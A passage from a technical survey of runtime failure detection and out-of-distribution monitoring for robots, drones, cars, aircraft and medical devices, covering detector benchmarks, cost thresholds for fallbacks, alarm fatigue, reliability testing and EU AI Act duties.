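Here μ(t) is the average score of one group of successful runs at time t, and w(t) can widen the margin when those runs vary more. Engineers choose h by using conformal prediction on a second group of successful runs. Xu and colleagues also gave Sentinel's consistency check a threshold of this kind, which improved it in 13 of 16 comparisons. In the peg task, where a successful run takes about 151 steps, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119.

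The team tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They also tested it under changed conditions, raising the camera by 10 cm during the run in simulation. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning towel with a green one. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so 50% is no better than chance. With the best detection score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages overstate the performance to expect in practice, because an engineer has to choose one score before knowing which will do best.

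The noise-based score usually raised its alarm well before a successful run would have ended, but not necessarily before the failure. In the published examples, the alarm came when the nut slipped from the gripper or a fold went wrong. That is early enough to stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but too late to keep it from dropping something fragile, such as a glass.

False alarms were the main weakness on the real robot. With thresholds set in ordinary conditions, most scores did worse in the changed scenes, and some flagged nearly every run. Xu and colleagues argue that successful runs in these scenes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. They also reset the thresholds using successful runs from each changed scene, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the change and collected about 20 such runs.

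### SAFE: monitoring tasks the monitor has never seen

Collecting runs for every task is impractical for a robot that takes spoken or written instructions. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained one monitor on several tasks and tested it on others.

At each decision, SAFE takes the list of numbers e from the policy's last internal layer. A small network g turns the list into a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up the values over the run:

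s(t) = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Training pushes this total up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so SAFE needs examples of both. The real-robot test used a single arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The team repeatedly chose three tasks at random to leave out of training. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones. The other methods also had access to failed runs.

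| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% | 76% | 54% |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 80% | 71% | 64% | 52% |

SAFE performs slightly worse on new tasks in simulation, but much worse on new tasks with the real arm. There, it beats the nearest-neighbour score by four points, which is less than the results typically vary from one choice of tasks to another. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

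People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, which gave a reference for judging the timing of SAFE's alarms. In simulation, the alarms often came before those marks. For one policy, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved, so the monitor was presumably detecting tasks or starting positions that the policy handles badly. Such an early alarm is very useful because the robot can skip the task. On the real arm, the published alarms came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped.

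The false-alarm guarantee did not hold reliably on new tasks. Gu and colleagues set thresholds on the seen tasks, and in three of five test settings the false-alarm rate on new tasks was higher than the rate they had chosen. New tasks break the exchangeability assumption behind the guarantee, so the guarantee fails on the kind of task for which they designed SAFE.

The team also had to correct for run length in one simulator, where a run ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out. Every failed run lasts the maximum time, so a monitor that only counted seconds would have appeared perfect. They therefore scored every run of a task at the time when that task's shortest run ended.

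### What the 2026 comparisons found

Later work supports SAFE's approach to new tasks, at least in simulation. *Progress Probes* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on six simulated tasks, training on three and testing on the other three for every possible split. SAFE's AUROC was 93% when it trained on all the tasks and 90% on new ones. The AUROC of FAIL-Detect's noise score fell from 90% to 63%. Sentinel's consistency check scored 48% in both cases, no better than chance.

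Their own monitor uses only successful runs. It estimates from the policy's internal features what fraction p of the task remains and compares this with the schedule of an average successful run of length T:

s(t) = p − (1 − t/T)

One monitor estimates what fraction of the task remains and subtracts the fraction that would remain in an average run. If an average run takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds, so an estimate of 80% gives a score of 0.3. The score stays near zero while the robot keeps to the average schedule and rises when the robot falls behind. The method reached an AUROC of 78% on six real-robot tasks. It can raise a false alarm on a slow run that would still succeed, so it is less suitable for tasks whose normal length varies widely.

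In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the risk of an action before the robot carries it out, whereas even the best earlier monitors react to what has already happened. One network scores the current image for signs of failure. A second predicts how the planned actions will change the image's features, and the monitor scores the predicted features in the same way. Either score can trigger the alarm. The table shows results for two policies on ten simulated tasks. The "first alarm" columns give the average share of a failed run that had passed before the alarm, with missed failures counted as 100%.

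| Monitor | OpenVLA policy, balanced accuracy | OpenVLA policy, first alarm | π₀ policy, balanced accuracy | π₀ policy, first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 77% | 33% | 87% | 40% |
| SAFE | 69% | 64% | 87% | 38% |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 53% | 81% | 86% | 45% |
| Sentinel's consistency check | – | – | 58% | 24% |

Predicting ahead helped a lot with OpenVLA, the weaker policy, but with π₀ it did no better than SAFE. The consistency check raised the earliest alarms and was the least accurate. A monitor that raises alarms in most runs can easily raise them early, so detection times are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates.

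Seligmann and colleagues use a version of the consistency check that takes less compute. It compares only the plans the robot uses and divides the difference between them by the robot's speed, because a small difference matters more in slow, precise work. They add a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's internal features, which is better at catching a robot that repeats the same failed action in a loop. Together, the two checks slow the policy by only 1% to 2%.

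Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, using about 80 runs for each combination of task and policy. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. On a kitchen task it was 1.00 with one policy and 0.74 with the other, so a good result with one policy is weak evidence that the monitor will work well with another. They warn against relying on the monitor alone for safety around people.

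### A fast alarm and a slower decision

Raising an alarm is easier than deciding how to respond. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide the work between a fast check and a slow one. They tested the two together on a delivery drone with a conventional flight controller.

1. An object detector lists what the camera shows, for example "a drone on the red box".
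2. A small language model turns this text into a list of numbers, and the monitor compares it with lists from ordinary flights. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm.
3. A large language model then decides whether the object matters and, if so, which fallback to use.
4. While waiting for the answer, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback. This usually makes it slow down.

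In 500 simulated emergencies, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that began planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These simulations tested whether the drone could carry out the decision, but not whether the decision was right. In a separate test with written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

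On a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast alarm, and the large model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone was on the landing spot, the model selected a different spot.

Describing scenes in words also reduced false alarms about irrelevant changes. In a driving simulator, a monitor that compared images directly raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes, but on 57% when its stored images came only from other routes, because the new streets looked slightly different. The best text-based monitor caught 95% of the strange scenes with 5% false alarms, although it received perfect lists of objects for this test.

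The language models tested are now outdated. On the real drone, GPT-4 took 19 seconds to answer, and a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 47 metres in that time. Current models would probably decide better, but the robot's plan still has to allow for any delay.

### Stopping with a hot pan, a patient or one foot in the air

An alarm prevents harm only if

time of alarm + duration of fallback < time of harm

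Published detection times cover only the first term. Gu and colleagues let the failed runs continue, and Seligmann and colleagues leave recovery to future work, so neither result shows how much damage an alarm would have prevented.

If a robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil at one metre per second stops suddenly, the oil can climb roughly v²/2g, or 5 cm, up the side, enough to spill from many frying pans. Slowing down gently avoids this, but holding the pan in mid-air isn't safe for long either, because somebody may reach underneath or the alarm may have come because the grip is slipping. A better fallback is to return the pan to the hob along the path the arm has just followed, which a conventional controller can do without the learned policy. If the hob is half a metre away and the arm moves at 250 mm per second, this takes two seconds, so an alarm that comes as the pan starts to slip is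 too late.

For a robot that lifts a patient from a bed into a chair, the best time for an alarm is before the patient's weight leaves the bed, because the robot can still refuse the lift and the patient can wait for a nurse. Halfway through the lift, freezing would leave the patient hanging and letting go would drop them, so the robot has to lower them onto the nearest safe surface. A false alarm at that point is also dangerous, so engineers could reasonably make the monitor very sensitive before the lift and less sensitive during it. FAIL-Detect's changing threshold could be adapted for this, but engineers would have to set it by the risk at each moment as well as by how much successful runs vary.

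A walking robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step, and perhaps take several more, before it can stand still. It may need the policy that set off the alarm to do this. A partial solution, based on Sinha and colleagues' planner, is to choose each step so that a separate, simpler controller can still bring the robot to a stable stance. The robot would have to walk more slowly, and it might have to avoid staircases where it could not stop safely.

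## Missed inputs, false alarms and fallbacks: a calculation for each sector

A walking robot that always stays close to a stable stance gives up some speed on every step, including the many steps on which nothing is wrong. Every fallback has a price like this, and an alarm is worth raising only if it prevents more expected harm than the fallback costs. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong, M the cost of acting on a wrong output, and F the cost of the fallback. If the fallback always averts the harm, the rule is:

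raise an alarm if p · M > F, which means if p > F/M

The table applies this rule to four machines. All the costs are assumptions, in units of one brief, needless stop on an empty road.

| Machine and fallback | Cost of a miss | Cost of an easy fallback | Threshold for p | Cost of a dangerous fallback | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 10,000 | 1 (empty road) | 0.01% | 500 (lorry close behind) | 5% |
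| Aircraft goes around | 100,000 | 100 (clear weather, plenty of fuel) | 0.1% | 5,000 (low fuel, storm nearby) | 5% |
| Screening device refers the patient | 1,000 | 10 (specialist next door) | 1% | 100 (specialist a day's journey away) | 10% |
| Robot arm stops | 1,000 | 1 (empty gripper) | 0.1% | 600 (pan of hot oil) | 60% |

On the empty road, the car should brake even if the model is 99.9% likely to be right, but with a lorry close behind, the same reading of the sign doesn't justify braking. No fixed threshold suits both situations, so the braking software needs data on what is behind the car as well as on how unusual the image is.

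The harms in this calculation can be hard to estimate. FlightGlobal describes a debate, under way since about 2010, over whether landing from an unstable approach might be less dangerous than going around. Until somebody settles that question, nobody can calculate the aircraft's threshold with much confidence.

A fallback can also fail to prevent the harm. If it works with probability q, the rule becomes p · q · M > F. If stopping the arm with the hot oil prevents the accident only half the time, p would have to exceed 600/(0.5 × 1,000), or 120%, so the arm shouldn't stop even when the model is certain to be wrong. It needs a different fallback, such as putting the pan back on the hob.

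Late alarms also lower q. *RESCUE* (2026) examined how long simulated robots could still recover from a failure in progress. An alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often passed early. On one set of tasks, a monitor modelled on SAFE timed its alarms no better than random. If q is only 0.27, every threshold in the table rises almost fourfold.

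The model can be wrong because it misreads a familiar input or because the input is unfamiliar. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for an engineer who knows exactly how likely each input is under both sources:

reject if r(x) + (C₂ − C₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > C₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss if x is familiar, π is the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD), and g(x) is how many times more likely x is under the unfamiliar source than under the training data. C₁ is the loss from rejecting a familiar input, C₂ is the loss from using the model's output on an OOD input, and C₃ is the loss from rejecting an OOD input. The best score therefore adds an error detector to an OOD detector, so neither side in the dispute over what monitors should target is entirely right.

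If π is 1 in 1,000, C₂ − C₃ is 10,000, C₁ is 1, and the model never misreads familiar inputs, the car should brake whenever g(x) exceeds 0.1. This includes many images that are more likely under the training data than under the unfamiliar source. In practice, nobody knows g(x) for unfamiliar inputs that have not yet occurred. Franc and colleagues also point out that the costs are often in different units, such as injuries and minutes. As an alternative, they propose that engineers limit the share of familiar inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted.

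### Why most alarms about rare events are wrong

Assume that 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. In general, with d as the detection rate and f as the false positive rate:

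share of alarms that are right = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

A perfect detection rate would raise this share only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same argument about warnings to drivers. Collisions are so rare that most warnings are false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

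A detector like this can still be worth having. Only about 1 in 19,000 of the inputs it accepts is OOD, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all inputs. The machine should act on an alarm only if p exceeds the cost threshold. Assuming for simplicity that the model is wrong on every OOD input and right on every ordinary one, p after an alarm is 1.9%. That is high enough to justify an easy fallback in all four machines, but not a dangerous one in any of them. For example, the car should brake on an alarm when the road is empty, but ignore the alarm when the lorry is close behind.

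### From a false alarm rate to alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. The input rates and tolerable numbers of alarms in the table are assumptions.

| Machine | Inputs | False alarms at a rate of 1% | Tolerable number | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 frames a second | 360 an hour | 1 in 40 hours | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Aircraft | 10 frames a second for 3 minutes | 18 per approach | 1 in 1,000 approaches | 1 in 1.8 million |
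| Screening device | 500 patients a year | 5 a year | 25 a year | 1 in 20 |
| Robot arm | 2 checks a second | 72 an hour | 1 per eight-hour shift | 1 in 58,000 |

A false alarm rate that would be acceptable in a clinic would make a car undrivable, because the car processes far more inputs. Comparing false alarm rates across sectors is therefore of little use without the number of inputs each system processes.

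The usual remedy is to filter alarms over time. The security-camera software in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) counts a detection as an event only if the object persists over several consecutive frames. For fire and smoke, it also applies a cooldown period at each location.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row removes few of the car's false alarms, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and false alarms come in runs, like the traffic detector's misses. Assume that a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 frames falsely flagged each hour then form about 36 runs averaging ten frames each, and 29 of those runs last at least three frames, which leaves 29 false alarms an hour. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in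 a million, and the car would have a false alarm about once in 28 hours, roughly 800 times less often. To reach that rate when false alarms come in runs, the filter would have to require 67 flagged frames in a row, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 90 metres.

Measurements on a driving system also show only a small benefit. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor for a network that locates objects in three dimensions. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the cases it should flag, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 82.6% using single frames and 77.4% using eight frames together. With the threshold set to catch 80%, the best version still had a false alarm rate of about 50%.

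Engineers can instead limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole task, as conformal prediction does. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence from step to step and keeps the chance of any false alarm during the task below a chosen limit, as long as the learned safety condition it checks holds. Limits that engineers set from past data are less reliable. In *RESCUE*, the SAFE-style monitor had a false-alarm target of 5% but produced 26.5%.

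### What people do with alarms

When the fallback is a person, too many false alarms can make that person less reliable. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses have worked with bedside monitor alarms for decades. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action.

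In intensive care, about 76% of these alarms correctly reported the patient's state, but only 13% called for a response. An OOD monitor has the same problem when it correctly detects fog in the image of the stop sign but the model still classifies the sign correctly, because there is nothing to fix.

Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the same patient had set off many needless ones in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms, would explain this. But the sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse with a very sick patient may have been busy.

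Extra alarms seem to delay responses to severe alarms less than responses to milder ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to delay the response to severe alarms by one second, but only about five for milder ones. Part of the gap may come from the equipment, since staff had to confirm severe alarms at the bedside while milder ones could fall silent by themselves. The result still suggests that designers should keep a distinct signal for the few alarms that matter most. The busiest of the three departments had about 18 alarms per nurse per hour, one-twentieth of the 360 from the car's camera.

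Drivers who do respond take an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, according to an analysis cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on how people take over from an automated car. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and 575 metres in 19.79. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system that allows only the average time will give many of them too little time. Asking much earlier doesn't fully solve this, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm.

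The danger can continue after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied real drivers who took over from assistance systems. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the handover, and in 78.5% of them the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five before. When the driver braked, time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average. Many of these drivers were already watching the road, since about two-thirds of those who braked or steered had begun before the system switched off. A driver surprised by an alarm would probably do worse.

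### How much a monitor can contribute to a failure target

Assume that a model on its own causes a hazardous event once in 100,000 hours, and that the target is once in 100 million hours, like the strictest target for random hardware failures in cars. Let h be the model's hazard rate and c the coverage, here meaning the share of hazardous errors that the monitor catches and the fallback averts. Let a be the number of false alarms per hour, and b the chance that a needless fallback causes an equally serious event:

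remaining hazard rate = h · (1 − c) + a · b

Cutting the accident rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 99.9% coverage, even if needless fallbacks are harmless. If we assume that one needless fallback in 10,000 causes an accident, one false alarm every 10,000 hours adds another 10⁻⁸ per hour and doubles the total.

Coverage depends on every step from detection to fallback. If a flawless detector gives drivers five seconds' warning but one driver in five needs longer, coverage is at most 80%, and the hazard rate falls only to one event in 500,000 hours. The three runway monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors, so they would at best halve the hazard rate.

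The 99.9% must also hold for the inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose a tenth of hazardous errors happen when the lens is frosted, and the monitor catches only half of those but 99.9% of the rest. It then catches 94.9% overall, and the remaining hazard is 51 times the target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns of such shared failures when a monitor and the component it guards rely on similar input data. A neural network that processes camera images and an autoencoder that checks the same images are an obvious example.

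Software engineers have long known not to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

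Testing can reveal such shared failures only when they are fairly common. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, are more optimistic about driverless freight trains. Their design has three modules, each with one neural network and one conventional vision program, and a module reports an obstacle if either one does. They propose a statistical test of independence and calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h. Using different kinds of software should reduce shared errors, but two cameras in the same fog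 can still both miss an obstacle. If the two programs are independent, the probability that a module misses an obstacle is the product of their separate miss probabilities, but their false alarms roughly add together. The design therefore suits trains better than cars, because a freight train can usually stop for a false alarm without another one running into it.

### Three billion hours without a failure

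Showing by testing that a failure rate is low takes a very long record, about 3/p hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p per hour. (The 3 is ln 20, because the chance of n hours without a failure, e^(−pn), has to fall to 1 in 20.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations may still have a true complication rate of 3%.

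Assuming each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall drives 5,000 hours a year, it would take the fleet more than 130 years to drive the three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate aviation's strictest target. Demonstrating a rate of at most one failure per 100 million hours would take about 13 years. Strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count. A single failure raises the required hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the target failure rate per hour.

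Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the faults in six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing the monitor separately doesn't by itself save time. To show 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor and fallback must handle 3,000 independent hazardous errors without missing any. A model that makes one such error in 100,000 hours takes 300 million hours to make 3,000, as long as it would take to test the complete system against the target of one in 100 million hours. Engineers can produce errors much faster in a simulator, but the result then covers only the kinds of error they thought to simulate.

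Applying these thresholds takes evidence too. On the empty road, the car may accept an image only if the chance of an error is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this for images with a given score takes 30,000 independent labelled examples without a mistake. An hour of motorway video has 36,000 frames but far fewer distinct scenes.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test runs may depend on one another, a perfect record can sometimes give less confidence than a record with a few failures, plausibly because the tests may have kept repeating the same easy situation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that road tests alone can't show extremely low failure rates. Engineers can add other evidence, but it has to be very strong.

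### Why hardware targets do not fit model errors

The calculations above treat a model's errors as if they occurred at a steady rate, like relay failures. But software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and, as Butler and Finelli explain, cause errors whenever an input triggers them. Unlike replacing a broken relay, restarting a network doesn't fix the problem, because the network will make the same mistake on the same image.

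A failure target per hour becomes very strict when converted into a target per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that software receiving ten inputs a second may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵ to keep the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. That figure assumes that every input carries the same independent risk and that any failure is a failure of the whole system. Neither assumption holds for a neural network that processes camera images, because its errors come in runs and most wrong frames do no harm.

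A model's error rate also depends as much on where it operates as on the model itself. Assume that a driverless car has one hazardous event per 100 million hours on clear roads and one per 100,000 hours in snow. In a city where 1% of driving hours are snowy, its overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and snow accounts for about 91% of that. If the company moves the car to a city where 20% of driving hours are snowy, the rate rises 18-fold, even though the car's hardware and software are unchanged.

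## How binding the duty to monitor is in each sector

If moving a company's driverless cars to a snowier city would raise their accident rate 18-fold, someone should detect the danger before accidents reveal it. Whether the law requires anyone to monitor for it depends on the machine and the country. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach, affecting all four sectors, but its main duties for AI in products do not apply until August 2028, and none of them mentions out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

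### How the AI Act reaches each sector

The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI. AI in a product is high-risk if it is the whole product or a safety component of it, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Eye-screening software qualifies because a notified body has to assess it.

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the Medical Device Regulation, and makers of products under Section A must meet the Act's duties as well as the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars and aircraft. Makers of these products have almost no direct duties under the Act as makers of high-risk AI, because the EU brings the requirements into each sector's own rules instead. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI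 enters into force*.

The EU's instructions for Section B are stricter for machinery than for aircraft or cars. The EU requires the new AI rules for machinery, due by August 2028, to reflect the Act's duties, including those on post-market monitoring and incident reports. The Commission only has to take the Act's technical requirements "into account" in aviation rules on AI safety components. It has no deadline, and the instruction does not cover post-market monitoring. A similar instruction applies to the rules on cars, so the Commission could consider the Act's robustness duty, decide that the existing vehicle rules are good enough, and change nothing.

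Medical devices face the firmest duties, but makers have more time and may get some relief. The EU postponed the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the explanatory recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards had made compliance harder than expected. If a maker sells even one unit of a product model before that date, later units of the same model are exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. The text on this exemption does not mention retraining. If retraining counts as a significant change, a maker that updates an exempt product's AI after a drift alarm takes on all the AI Act's duties, which it could avoid by leaving the outdated AI in place.

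The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects patients at least as well as the Act. It can then limit the Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and robustness for those devices. It cannot use this power to limit post-market monitoring, which is the duty best suited to dealing with drift.

For machinery, the duty to monitor depends largely on the disputed term "self-evolving". The new AI requirements will cover only high-risk AI, and AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs an outside assessment. If a frozen network is not "self-evolving", a forklift with a person-detecting camera usually doesn't need that assessment, so the new AI requirements would seem not to apply to it either.

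### What the high-risk duties demand

The maker of an eye-screening device will have to meet four duties relevant to monitoring. The risk-management duty requires it to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them. The maker can foresee that the device will receive some unfamiliar photographs, even though it can't predict every one, so it has to consider them. However, it could respond with better training data instead of a monitor.

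The European Commission's *Article 15*, the official text of the EU AI Act's robustness duty, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Makers "may" achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness.

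The same article requires makers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify whether to count inputs the system refused. Whether they were counted made a large difference to IDx-DR's sensitivity in the German clinic, and a maker could apparently print either figure.

The duty on human oversight comes closer to requiring a monitor. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must enable the people overseeing a device to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A nurse can act on a result of "insufficient quality", but sees nothing unusual if the device returns "not detected" for a sharp photograph of macular degeneration. A maker arguably can't meet this duty without some check for unfamiliar diseases, but the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

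Human oversight also helps little when events move faster than a person can react. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role that includes alerts, override and recovery.

The fourth duty is post-market monitoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as makers collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether they need to take corrective or preventive action. This is better suited to detecting drift than single misread photographs.

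The Omnibus made this duty less specific. By 2 September 2027, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans, instead of the binding template it was going to adopt. A binding template could have required every maker to report, for example, the share of inputs its device refuses.

The Act comes closest to OOD detection in its recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it meets "certain anomalies" or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". Detecting anomalies could include OOD detection, and checking the boundaries means monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), but both are only examples of what a maker might do.

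### Guidance, standards and liability

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes further in its guide to the robustness duty, writing that a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose. The system should alert someone when its robustness is compromised, and shut itself down if nobody responds within a safe time. AESIA also wants makers to try to detect silent failures, in which a model gets worse without visible error.

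The guide is not binding. Its two worked examples are a system that detects false reports and one that ranks employees for promotion. Both can stop with little risk, unlike a car on a freeway. AESIA also wants systems to stay accurate on inputs that are within the domain but missing from the training data. A car that did this would correctly read the stop sign in light fog, whereas a perfect OOD detector would reject it. The guide therefore supports monitoring the ODD more clearly than it supports OOD detection.

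AESIA wrote the guide to help makers until harmonised standards are ready, and in it names a draft standard, prEN 18229-2, as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so the committee that writes it will largely decide what "as resilient as possible" means in practice. The European Ombudsman raised the openness of this work with the Commission on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Omnibus lets machinery makers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own, so the same standard could set the practical rule for both eye-screening devices and factory cameras.

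Liability may create pressure sooner. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer could ask why the maker had not used a well-known detection method. The maker could answer that the evidence is mixed, since the three runway monitors together did only slightly better than rejecting images at random. That defence would be much weaker if a simple check, such as the drone's limits on height and camera tilt, would have caught the problem.

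### The four sectors compared

| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices | Robots and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves, and when | EU: a national authority, before sale. US: the maker certifies, and NHTSA can act after sale | EASA or the FAA, before sale | The FDA or a notified body, before sale for most AI devices | Usually the maker, before sale. In the EU, a notified body for six categories |
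| Is OOD detection named? | Only in an optional annex to ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in EASA's objective DA-02 | No | No |
| Status of the closest text | EU law on leaving the ODD; a voluntary specification on OOD data | Guidance, with binding rules proposed | EU law on monitoring after sale; draft US guidance on input quality and drift | EU law on protective devices, from January 2027 |
| Single inputs or drift? | Single moments on the road, and the fleet's record over time | Both | Mostly drift | Single events |
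| Who acts on an alarm? | The car, a driver or remote staff | The pilots, or an automatic backup | The operator or a doctor for one image; the maker and the hospital for drift | A safety controller, which stops the machine |
| How does a miss come to light? | A crash, a near miss or a traffic violation | An incident report or recorded flight data | Often months later, if at all | Usually at once, through injury or damage |

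Aviation has the most explicit text on monitoring, but it is only guidance. It still has considerable practical force, because an applicant who ignores it must persuade EASA by other means before selling a product. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving toward requirements for each area of aviation, so the guidance may become more specific. The EU's rule for automated cars has more legal force, but it covers only the stated limits of the ODD.

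Enforcement after sale works only if somebody discovers the errors. Waymo knew about the Bay Area work-zone entries by the next day, but a patient with a wrong "not detected" result may not find out for years. Medical regulators nevertheless rely heavily on monitoring after sale. Because errors can stay hidden, regulators have reason to ask for more evidence before approval about how a device handles individual inputs, especially if it gives results without a doctor.

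Most machinery reaches the market without outside assessment. This is reasonable for a robot arm behind a light curtain, since engineers can calculate how often the curtain will fail, but much harder to defend for a household robot whose learned policy selects what to hand to a child. Unless another rule requires a notified body to assess the robot, its maker can decide alone how much monitoring is enough.

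### Whether rules should name a technique

People argue about how specific safety rules for AI should be, and most of their arguments apply to OOD detection, though they seldom mention it by name.

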